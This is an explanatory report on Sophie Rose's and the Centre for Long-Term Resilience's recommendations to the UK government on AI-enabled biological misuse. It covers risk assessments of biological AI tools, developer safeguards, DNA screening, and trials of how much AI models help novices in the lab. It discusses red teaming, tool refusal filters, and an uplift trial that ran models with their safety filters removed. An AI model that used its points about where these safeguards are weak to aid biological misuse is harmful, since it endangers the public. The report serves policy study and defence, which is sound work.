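# Sophie Rose's policy recommendations to the UK government on AI-enabled biological misuse

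## Sophie Rose's proposals and the UK Biological Security Strategy

Sophie Rose is a biosecurity policy specialist who advised the UK government in 2023 and 2024 on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from helping people misuse biology. She was then senior biosecurity policy adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent London think tank that works on extreme risks. She and her colleagues wanted the government to regularly assess what AI models built for biology can do. They also wanted safeguards and guidelines for the developers of these models, and wanted sellers of made-to-order DNA to check customers' identities and orders.

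Rose has a degree in human biology from Stanford and a master's in infectious disease epidemiology from Johns Hopkins, where she was later a fellow at the Center for Health Security, according to *Sophie Rose*, an undated FAS profile. After the outbreak of Covid-19, she co-founded 1Day Sooner, a non-profit for people who want to volunteer for high-impact medical studies, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*.

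The advice came out over about six months, according to the dates in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's (CLTR) *Our Work*. On 18 October 2023, Rose and her colleague Cassidy Nelson published a report on AI-facilitated biological weapon development. CLTR published a report on screening orders for synthetic DNA on 21 November, and a policy paper on biological AI models by James Smith, Rose, Richard Moulange and Nelson on 27 March 2024. A companion post explained why CLTR preferred risk assessments of these models to direct tests. On 30 April 2024, Rose answered questions from the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, which was looking into engineering biology, the design of biological systems for practical use. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), is the only one of these documents in which the words are hers alone, so it is the best guide to her own priorities.

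### The steps to misuse

CLTR's proposals depend on a distinction between frontier models and biological tools. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and they answer questions in plain language on almost any subject. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, define biological tools as "narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data". A model that predicts or designs proteins is an example. Users of these tools generally need to know some biology already, whereas a chatbot can explain it to a beginner, so the two kinds of model may help different people.

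In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose describe working through the development of a biological weapon step by step, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and asking at each step what AI-enabled tools would change. They thought that without this detail people would either overstate the threat or miss it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lays out a typical chain of this kind, which Nelson had described in earlier work with Anders Sandberg. In this chain, somebody forms an intention and then an idea, turns the idea into biological data, turns the data into something physical, grows and tests it, and finally releases it. Failure at any step ends the attempt.

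Rose tried to reassure the Lords somewhat, saying that a biological tool supplies one piece of enabling information and the person still has to carry out everything else. She did not expect someone with an undergraduate training in biology to manage more sophisticated engineering, though she added that the capabilities were becoming easier to get. She named two places to intervene: access to physical materials, and the questions that AI models will answer. Piers Millett, who gave evidence beside her and runs the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, thought the best place to intervene was the step from digital design to physical biology, because someone has to order the DNA at that point.

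The chain of steps is reassuring only as long as AI helps with one step at a time. In an invented example, a person who must complete five steps, with a 50% chance at each, has about a 3% chance of completing them all. A tool that makes one step certain doubles this to about 6%, while a tool that raises the chance at every step to 75% raises it to about 24%. These figures assume a single attempt, but a person can try again. Modest help at every step can therefore matter more than a lot of help at one, and Smith and colleagues warned that biological tools could help at multiple steps.

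The evidence on this point was thin when Rose spoke. She cited studies by RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which had found that AI gave little help with planning an attack. She was more interested in a later stage, when an experiment fails and the person running it does not know why. Normally a more senior colleague helps them solve the problem. A chatbot that could do the same in real time, using pictures of the results, would remove an obstacle that stops many people.

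*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, examined that possibility by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was in a given year. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, but the experts evidently agreed with Rose that help in the laboratory was the main capability to monitor.

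### What the government had already promised

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological misuse. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which makes policy on AI and engineering biology. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research.

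When Rose made her proposals, the government already had a *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It aims to make the UK resilient to all biological threats by 2030 and a world leader in "responsible innovation", which here means developing biotechnology while keeping its risks in check. The government set itself 15 priority outcomes, each with a lead department, under four headings: understand, prevent, detect and respond. Three "strategic enablers" support them: leadership and coordination within government, the science base and life sciences industry, and international leadership. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, coordinates the strategy.

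Most of the outcomes have little to do with AI and cover areas such as hospital diagnostics, border checks on plants and animals, drug-resistant infections and the cleaning of contaminated sites. AI misuse falls mainly under outcome 5, on responsible innovation, which DSIT leads, and partly under outcome 6, on preventing biological weapons. A Conservative government wrote the Strategy, but McFadden (2024), the Labour minister then responsible, told Parliament in October 2024 that the new government had adopted it.

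Rose told the Science and Technology Committee that the Strategy was an immense improvement on its predecessor. She praised its formal central leadership, its commitment to lead internationally on responsible innovation, and its investment in biosurveillance (the systematic watch for diseases and other biological threats). But the government had published only a summary of short, medium and longer-term priorities, and she wanted specific milestones and targets for each outcome. Asked for an example, she said that by mid to late 2024 the government should state which areas of responsible innovation it meant to lead in, and produce a road map to the end of the Strategy's period. She also wanted sustained funding in proportion to the risks described in the Strategy, so that departments could do what they had promised. She called such spending an insurance policy against another bill like that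 for Covid-19.

At the end of the session, Lord Lucas asked both witnesses for their top three recommendations to the next government. Rose wanted the government to build up its own capacity to assess risk, so that it could regulate in time if necessary and otherwise leave innovation alone. She also wanted a stepwise approach to DNA screening, starting with public guidance on good practice, and a process for better overseeing research with dual-use implications.

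### Oversight of dual-use research

Dual-use research is work meant to do good that someone else could use to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus becomes resistant to a drug may help doctors, but it may also help someone who wants to make the virus resistant. Rose wanted to keep the benefits of such research while making scientists more aware of where it might lead and getting them to handle it properly. This is the least developed of her three requests, because she raised it only in this last answer and did not say who should run the process or what powers it should have.

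British law already controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive of some work with modified organisms, and bans biological weapons. Much of this law applies to particular organisms and the places where people handle them, which makes it harder to regulate projects whose danger lies in the knowledge they produce or in a computer model.

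UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated on 2 June 2026, comes closer to what Rose described. It now covers research based on what it might enable as well as the organism involved. Its examples include the use of AI in work on pathogens or toxins, AI-driven experiments without human intervention, and unrestricted access to computational tools that could enable risky research. Applicants must identify possible misuse and first consider safer ways of answering the same question. Their institutions should assess the specific project's risks from the start and keep watching for new ones, and grant holders must tell UKRI if the risk grows. UKRI can ask for outside expert opinion, require a formal risk assessment before work begins, or attach conditions to the grant. It also promises that declaring a risk will not prejudice the funding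 decision, which is sensible because researchers who expected to lose a grant would have a reason not to declare one.

UKRI's policy does much to raise awareness but less to provide oversight. Much of the responsibility stays with researchers and their institutions, whom UKRI only "encourages" to seek independent advice and oversight. The policy also binds only those who receive UKRI funding, so it does not cover a company that trains a biological tool with private investment or a laboratory funded entirely by charitable grants. Rose had asked for a process established by the government, which could apply more widely than a funder's terms and conditions.

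### Milestones

The government has reported on the Strategy twice since Rose gave evidence. In July 2025 it published the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), with aims for the following 12 months under each heading. A year later it published the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), which gives progress and new 12-month aims for each of the 15 outcomes and three enablers. This format is close to what Rose wanted.

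The UK Government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) state that it had delivered all of the short-term commitments, but several of these were to scope a system, conduct an audit or draw up a plan, which are fairly easy to complete. The aims set in July 2025 are a better test, because the government had to account for them a year later.

| Subject | Aim set in July 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
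|---|---|---|
| Biothreats Radar, a shared early-warning display | Full operation across the four nations | In use in 14 departments and agencies, including during a hantavirus outbreak |
| National pandemic exercise | Hold it in autumn 2025 | Done, as Exercise Pegasus; findings due in winter 2026 |
| Rapid genetic testing for severe respiratory infections | Extend from 10 to up to 30 NHS trusts | 18 sites active; 30 is still the aim |
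| Engineering biology combined with AI and other new technologies | Develop "proportionate policy solutions" | An AISI report on trends in AI; options for legislation still to scope |

Where an aim included a number or a season, an outsider can see what happened, including the shortfall in hospital testing. The aim in the last row, the one on Rose's subject, has neither. When officials restated this commitment in 2026 before reporting on it, they mentioned sensitive biological data and DNA screening but left out the combination of biology with emerging technologies. That subject reappeared in the aims for the next year, which said the government would scope options to legislate, "as soon as parliamentary time allows", including on dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities. This is a more serious intention than anything in the 2025 report, but it isn't a milestone in Rose's sense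 because it sets no date. The Starmer government that published it has since left office.

The result was similar for Rose's own example. DSIT named its priorities for responsible innovation in the July 2025 report, perhaps a year later than she had suggested: DNA screening, the convergence of engineering biology with AI and automation, a culture of safe innovation, the security of biological data, and horizon scanning. Neither report includes a road map to 2030 for these priorities. The UK Government has a framework with measures of progress for every outcome, but it is internal, and some of the work is secret for national security reasons. Officials may therefore have the milestones Rose asked for, without anyone outside government being able to check them.

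Other assessments have been more favourable. Mauroni, an American analyst commenting on the 2026 report in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy*, praises the clear language and achievable objectives. King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* assesses the first report and finds that delivery has mostly matched ambition, but that the government was "light on how to operationalise the strategy" across departments working in silos. Rose had also worried about this, telling the Lords that departments needed to work together quickly enough to keep up with a fast-moving field.

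Labour followed Rose's recommendation that the next government keep the Biosecurity Leadership Council, a group of outside experts that DSIT had set up in 2023. Rose and Millett both sat on it. Millett valued it as an informal way for scientists to raise worries with the government. Before that there had been a police tip line, which people hesitated to use for anything short of a serious suspicion. Rose valued the council for testing whether a proposed measure would capture the risk in question or also catch a lot of harmless work. Under Labour it became the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, under the science minister, Lord Vallance. The panel had met six times by July 2025, and it recommended the screening guidance that DSIT later published. A second group of experts has since joined.

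### Funding and the AI Biosecurity Lab

In its 2026 report, the UK Government listed over £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £1 billion for the animal and plant health laboratories at Weybridge and £580 million for the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Around £1 billion more supports a new pandemic strategy. Nearly all of this money pays for buildings, stockpiles, surveillance and testing, which the country would need for a natural outbreak anyway. The item closest to Rose's subject was £115 million for defences against threats from AI, covering both biological security and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

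The AI Biosecurity Lab followed on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation backed by up to £300 million. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. Up to two thirds of the total is therefore help in kind, mostly the use of the companies' own products, which cannot pay for biologists' salaries or laboratory equipment.

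The lab will first work on detecting emerging threats earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. Rose's evidence partly supports this choice. She told the Lords that once an outbreak is under way, the response is much the same whether it began in nature, in an accident or in an attack, so better defences help in all three cases. But she also said that biological threats were worth the effort to prevent, with as many barriers as possible in the way of someone who wants to do harm. The Cabinet Office includes prevention in the lab's general mission, but not among its first jobs.

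It is also unclear whether the money meets her request for sustained funding. To explain why sustained funding mattered, Millett had told the committee that the UK's budget for helping other countries reduce biological threats more or less disappeared between the 2018 and 2023 strategies, and was uncertain from year to year once it returned. The Cabinet Office announced a total for the lab without saying how many years it has to last, and hopes for philanthropic money later. Rose also wanted departments to have the means to keep their promises, but the lab is outside the departments and works as their partner.

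It is harder to say whether the sum is in proportion to the risk. The government reviewed all its biosecurity spending before 2025 but did not include the results in its report. If the expert forecast is right and each epidemic causes exactly 100,000 deaths, the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means 1,200 more expected deaths a year worldwide. That would justify considerable spending on precautions, but it doesn't establish how much the UK should spend, or whether the next pound should go to a vaccine programme or to finding out what AI models can do.

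The rest of the October package is more relevant to that last question. According to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's, the lab is part of about £600 million of spending on threats from AI, along with £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens and a further £120 million for AISI. The AISI money is not only for biology, but Rose named AISI when she told the Lords that the government needed its own people who could say, periodically and with confidence, what AI models could do and how dangerous those capabilities were in different people's hands.

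## Regular government risk assessments of biological AI tools

The first recommendation in CLTR's March 2024 paper was that the government regularly assess what biological AI tools can do, since the tools keep changing. Smith and colleagues proposed reviewing the whole range of tools, using scientific and professional literature and consulting experts, to identify which categories carried the highest risk. Officials could then decide which standards or requirements should apply to which models, and where research on safeguards was most urgent.

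In the paper's summary, Smith and colleagues assign the risk assessments to AISI in the recommendation's heading and to DSIT in the text below it. These are compatible because AISI is part of DSIT, but it is unclear whether AISI's scientists or DSIT's policy officials would be in charge. The US Congress had previously considered a similar idea in the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

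### The case against starting with tests

AISI already evaluated frontier models by testing them directly, both with automated evaluations and through red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful information out of a model. Smith, Rose and colleagues advised against doing the same with biological tools, and they explain why in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*.

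Their first reason was the variety of the tools. Chatbots all take questions in ordinary language, so testers can put similar questions to several of them, though differences between models still cause trouble. Biological tools differ in their inputs and outputs. A test of whether a protein design model could produce a new toxin would be useless for a genome assembly program, which doesn't design proteins. Each test would also need people skilled in using that particular tool.

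The government could test only the riskiest biological tools, but it would first have to identify them. It can select frontier models for testing by developer, since a few companies make the leading ones. But the leading biological tools come from many universities and companies, and it is hard to predict which of them will produce the next model that needs testing.

Officials can also identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about 3 × 10^21 operations, which a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would finish in about 35 days. Halstead explains in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that regulators have set their thresholds far higher. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological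 sequences if they used more than 10^23 operations, over 30 times AlphaFold 2's total. Only three publicly known models appeared to exceed that threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, more than 3,000 times AlphaFold 2's total.

A regulator could lower the threshold until it covered AlphaFold 2, but it would then cover many harmless tools as well. AlphaFold 2 shows that a leading tool can need little compute, but not that compute and risk are unrelated among biological tools. Halstead treats whether they are related as an open question. The US threshold no longer applies, because the government revoked the order in January 2025 (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*).

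Smith and colleagues also doubted that anyone understood the steps to misuse well enough to rank the tools. A protein design model might help someone design a more dangerous agent, while a program that simulates experiments might reduce the number they had to run. Nobody knew which step was the main bottleneck, and the answer could differ between groups. People with few resources might gain most from a tool that made a known pathogen cheaper to build, while a well-funded group might gain most from one that helped design something new. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rush into testing the tools, but it also complicates the alternative, a review of published papers. Such a review can establish what a tool does, but which step stops most people depends on laboratories, money and skill, which papers on AI models rarely cover. Much would therefore depend on the experts whom the reviewers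 consulted.

Their last objection was that tests can themselves spread dangerous knowledge, because building one may require setting out how to complete a task needed to make a weapon. Halstead explains why this is worse for biological tools than for chatbots. Red teams mostly test whether a chatbot can give a beginner information that experts already have. With a biological tool, they may need to find out whether it can produce something nobody knew before, such as a design for a deadlier virus. To check the design, they might then have to make the virus, which would be expensive and very dangerous.

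### From survey to test

CLTR left testing open as an option if the risk assessment showed it was needed. It sketched a sequence that, for protein design models, would run roughly as follows.

1. Reviewers read the published work on these models and ask specialists what the models can do and how someone could misuse them. If this gives officials enough information to make a decision, the process stops here.
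2. If the category looks dangerous and the literature leaves an important question open, a red team probes some of the models for harmful output.
3. If the red team finds any, its results guide the design of an automated test, which officials can repeat on later models.
4. If a later model fails the automated test in one area, the red team looks for similar problems in neighbouring areas.

The government would therefore pay for costly, hazardous work only where cheaper, safer work had left serious doubt. The process is weakest when reviewers decide to stop after the first step. A developer who never looked for harmful uses will not have published any, so a lack of published evidence is only a weak sign that a tool is safe. Companies may also publish less about their models than universities do. Reviewers would need to distinguish categories that researchers had examined and found harmless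 from those that nobody had examined.

Rose also wanted the government to have its own experts so that it could repeat the assessments regularly. She described this to the Science and Technology Committee as "building government's muscle". She thought the risks were still too poorly understood for anything resembling regulation, but might eventually be large enough to justify it.

This order makes sense for a government that doesn't yet know what it would be regulating. But Rose did not say what finding would be enough, and without a threshold agreed in advance, each assessment could end with a recommendation for another. She did say that assessors should compare what a person can do with a model with what the same person can do with the internet. She added that this work needs companies to cooperate and give researchers access. That is a smaller obstacle for biological tools than for chatbots,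 because most of the leading biological tools are open source and anyone can download and run them.

### Would a literature review be enough?

Halstead, writing for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, calls recurring literature-based assessments "a natural first step". His proposal is slightly more specific than CLTR's. Governments would first list dangerous capabilities and estimate the risk each would create, then search the literature for released models that seemed to have them. This would make it harder to adjust the criteria to suit the results. He would keep the assessments confidential, because even a compilation of published findings could draw attention to dangerous ones. His support is not wholly independent, since he credits CLTR with the idea and thanks three of the four people who wrote its paper for comments on his drafts.

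*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a paper hosted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues for stronger measures. It compares biological models with other risky research, which must pass a formal review before it begins. The paper argues that voluntary risk assessment of new models "will not be sufficient", because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risk. It proposes regulating only a narrow set of advanced models at first.

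The disagreement with CLTR is mostly about timing. Reviewers of published work find out about a tool only after its release, and nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it. If a dangerous model is released between two reviews, the second comes too late to contain it. However, a rule that covers a narrow set of models needs a way to choose them, and a periodic survey could provide one. The two proposals would work better together than alone, but the survey has to come early enough, and lead to rules quickly enough, to affect models that developers have not yet released.

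A more basic objection is that the published research may not be able to show how much risk these tools pose. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which reviewed the published studies in 2024, found much of the work speculative or weak in its methods, and concluded that the models then available posed no immediate risk. Its discussion of biological tools cited the limits of AlphaFold, which learns patterns but includes almost no physics or chemistry and cannot account for acidity or temperature. The paper recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release and running properly controlled experiments.

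They do agree with CLTR that attention should shift from general-purpose models to those built for biology. But if the studies are poor, a summary of them will be poor too, however often the government repeats it. A literature review can establish a tool's capability fairly well, but it is much worse at establishing uplift, meaning how much better a person would do with the tool than without it. This matters because, as Halstead notes, thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI.

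The evidence that AI could help people develop biological weapons has grown stronger since 2024 but is not settled. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described it as "limited and contested". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI systems could give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but called for larger studies. Scientists have also used AI to produce new viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats this as a reason to build layers of defence before anyone demonstrates a weapon. The sceptics' conclusions about 2024 models are therefore a poor guide to 2026 models, but their criticism of the methods still applies, because a demonstration by skilled scientists does not show what a less skilled person could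 do.

### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which CLTR and RAND's European arm published in 2025, is the closest thing to a trial of CLTR's proposal. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. It found 1,131 tools and narrowed them down to 57 advanced ones. It then scored each one on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was, and combined these scores into a single rating.

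RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 required no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 61.5% of the "Red" tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

The 13 tools make up 23% of the 57 on the shortlist, which the team chose for being advanced. The share of dangerous tools among all 1,131 is unknown, because the team did not score the rest. Availability counted towards the rating, so an open tool was more likely to reach the top group than an equally capable closed one. Even so, a government would now be too late to restrict access to most of the 13, which are already open.

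In 2024, CLTR did not know how to identify the riskiest tools for testing. About a year later, a joint team narrowed more than a thousand tools to 13 for the Index. Zakaria presents the method as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, which would be the second step in CLTR's sequence. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a government review every two years could miss a whole generation of leading tools. The 57 tools also came from 24 countries, so the UK could assess them all but regulate only some of their developers.

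Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the team did not name the tools. Manlangit and colleagues, who wrote their paper at a hackathon in April 2026, think the team withheld the names deliberately to avoid helping anyone who wants to misuse the tools. This precaution is reasonable, and outsiders can still examine the method and the totals, which are public.

A harder problem for any index of this kind is that people can combine tools. In 2024, CLTR wrote that biological tools took considerable technical skill to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to work with them. This could let less expert people use the tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*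 (2026), an industry brief, adds that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of tools that developers have restricted. A tool given a low rating because only specialists could run it may need a higher one once an agent can run it for anybody.

Zakaria acknowledges that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, proposes addressing this by rating risk on capability, accessibility and possible consequences together, so that the same capability can be rated higher or lower depending on its context. An assessor using this approach would have to rate a tool again when a new agent learned to use it, even if the tool had not changed.

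RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, partly because it considers existing assessments too static. It plans to update the Observatory continuously, and eventually to have software search for new tools and a specialised language model screen them before experts review the results. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would see the detail. Developers would also get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own models, though RAND says this will not certify a model as safe. If the Observatory works as planned, it would remove the gap between reviews, but it would still rely on what developers write about their models, and so have the same blind spots as any other literature review.

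### What the government has adopted

Neither AISI nor DSIT appears to have publicly adopted regular assessments of biological tools. When Halstead wrote, AISI supported some work on these tools but had reported little about it. It may have done more in private, and there are good reasons to keep the findings confidential, but a government can announce that it carries out such assessments without releasing the results. *Biological AI models* (2026), a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the capabilities, infrastructure needs and practical readiness of 480 models. It is a broader study of the technology than the misuse assessment CLTR proposed, but it shows that a public body can survey models on this scale.

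The UK government may soon need something similar. In July 2026 it promised to consider legislation, and if that goes ahead, officials will have to decide which models it covers. They could use the ratings from RAND's observatory, which would be quicker than starting from scratch but would not give the government the in-house expertise that Rose wanted.

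## Safeguards and guidelines for AI developers

CLTR's other two recommendations covered what the government could ask of developers once it knew which biological tools were dangerous. Smith and colleagues wanted AISI and UKRI to fund and carry out research on technical safeguards, which are restrictions built into a model or into how people access it. They also wanted DSIT to write guidelines for responsible development, which developers would at first follow voluntarily.

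### Three kinds of safeguard

AISI already researched the safety of AI models in general, and Smith and colleagues asked it to include biological tools explicitly. They also wanted UKRI to invest in ways to make these tools safer and more secure, so that the government would have several options ready by the time it understood the risks better. They gave three examples, all of which still needed development and testing.

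A tool could refuse to output harmful biological sequences, even when the request looks innocent. But the developer needs a way to recognise a harmful sequence, and Rose told the Lords that even companies selling DNA had no agreed definition of one. A cautious filter will also block harmless designs that resemble dangerous ones, and the people most likely to want those designs are working on vaccines and treatments. Some tools produce predictions instead of sequences, and it is even harder to separate harmful predictions from harmless ones. For example, Rose mentioned tools that can identify mutations likely to help a virus evade immunity, but vaccine developers would also want to know about these mutations.

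A tool could instead refuse inputs related to pathogens with high pandemic risk. This is probably the simplest safeguard to build, because the developer can work from a list of pathogens and doesn't have to judge each result. It would prevent people from using the tool on the agents already known to be most dangerous, but it would also block legitimate work on them, such as developing a vaccine against a listed virus.

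The third option was to restrict some capabilities to certain users. This keeps out anonymous users and lets the vaccine scientist carry on, but users have to apply, wait and prove their identity. That is hardest for students, start-ups and scientists at institutions the developer doesn't know. Somebody also has to run the checks, which is awkward for a university group that gives its software away. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out how such a system could work. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the framework ties access to a tool's level of risk, which should spare users of low-risk tools most of the checks. Of the three safeguards, this one seems the least harmful to legitimate research, though it can't do much about an approved user who means harm.

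### Guidelines before regulation

The guidelines had the narrower purpose of preventing developers from releasing risky models without suitable protections. DSIT would write them as part of its broader work on voluntary commitments for AI. It would first ask developers of biological tools to promise to follow them, while officials looked into other ways to encourage compliance.

Smith and colleagues thought nobody yet understood the risks, or how to reduce them, well enough to decide what a law should cover, so they did not propose regulation. Their three recommendations would build that understanding and some of the infrastructure a later law might need.

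This is a fair argument about a law, but it applies to guidelines as well. DSIT could not tell developers which safeguards were suitable until researchers knew which ones were effective. Early guidelines could therefore include little more than good procedure, such as considering misuse before release and consulting a biosecurity expert. Even that would have been useful. Piers Millett told the Lords that companies had no established rules for whom to tell, when, and how much to make public if they discovered a worrying way to misuse their own tool. DSIT could have drafted those rules in 2024 without waiting for research on safeguards.

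### Questions that sound like a student's

Rose told the Science and Technology Committee that she was wary of regulating frontier models too soon. Without a law, AISI would depend on AI companies to let its researchers query their models.

Lord Drayson asked how the government could constrain AI companies that were not British. Rose did not settle that, but she pointed out that even a cooperative developer often cannot tell whether a question is dangerous. Up to a point, somebody planning to misuse biology asks the same questions as a PhD researcher, and she said it was technically difficult to get a model to recognise when the questions diverge. Developers already had ways to stop chatbots from producing biased or inappropriate content, but these did not work as well for biology, where the danger of an answer depends more on who is asking. Nearly everyone who asks about a failed experiment,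 for example, has an innocent reason.

She also urged great care in deciding whether to withhold information at all. The evidence at the time gave little reason to withhold much, since the RAND and OpenAI studies had found little uplift and her worry about live troubleshooting was still a prediction.

### Was she right about troubleshooting?

Results on written tests soon proved her right. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing to late 2025, a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024, within months of her evidence. By the end of 2025, every frontier model the institute tested could do so. The experts scored 44%, while the best systems scored a little over 80%. Rose had also imagined a user showing a chatbot pictures of the results, and models first beat experts at troubleshooting from images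 in mid-2025.

Other tests gave similar results. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 model in April 2026 and found that it outscored every expert on a set of written biology evaluations.

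A high score does not mean that a beginner can use the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the tasks were all on a computer. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. Still, someone with feasible instructions may not be able to carry them out.

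*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no help with the biology. The staff assessing their samples did not know which group each one came from.

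| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Success at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row, the main result, shows no benefit from AI. But so few people finished that it is very weak evidence either way. The data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

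Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. Rose had given the Lords almost the same example, of a researcher who doesn't understand why their cells aren't growing. One favourable result among several could be luck, and the difference was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly, but it is the result her argument would predict.

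Other details fit her account less well. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people learn by watching and doing.

Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, assembling DNA. Of the 56 people in the AI group who were originally scored as having picked the right materials, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Up to 41% of those 29 succeeded. The original success rate, 12 of 56 (21%), had made manual skill seem to be the obstacle. Many of the others had gone wrong before the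 hands-on work began, on a decision that AI should have been able to help with. Models released in 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

Rose seems to have picked the right capability to worry about, but nobody has yet shown that it is enough for a beginner to complete the whole process. AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consulted it more did better, the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found. AISI has not published enough about these studies to explain the difference. There are also signs that models remain weaker at real laboratory work than their exam results suggest. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. The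 best scored 59.2% and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%.

Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would help settle the matter. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such studies every six months, because slow, rigorous trials do not fit AI companies' release schedules. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them. This is also the best argument for CLTR's second recommendation, since research on safeguards takes time and a government that waits for proof of harm will start too late.

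### Stronger protections on chatbots

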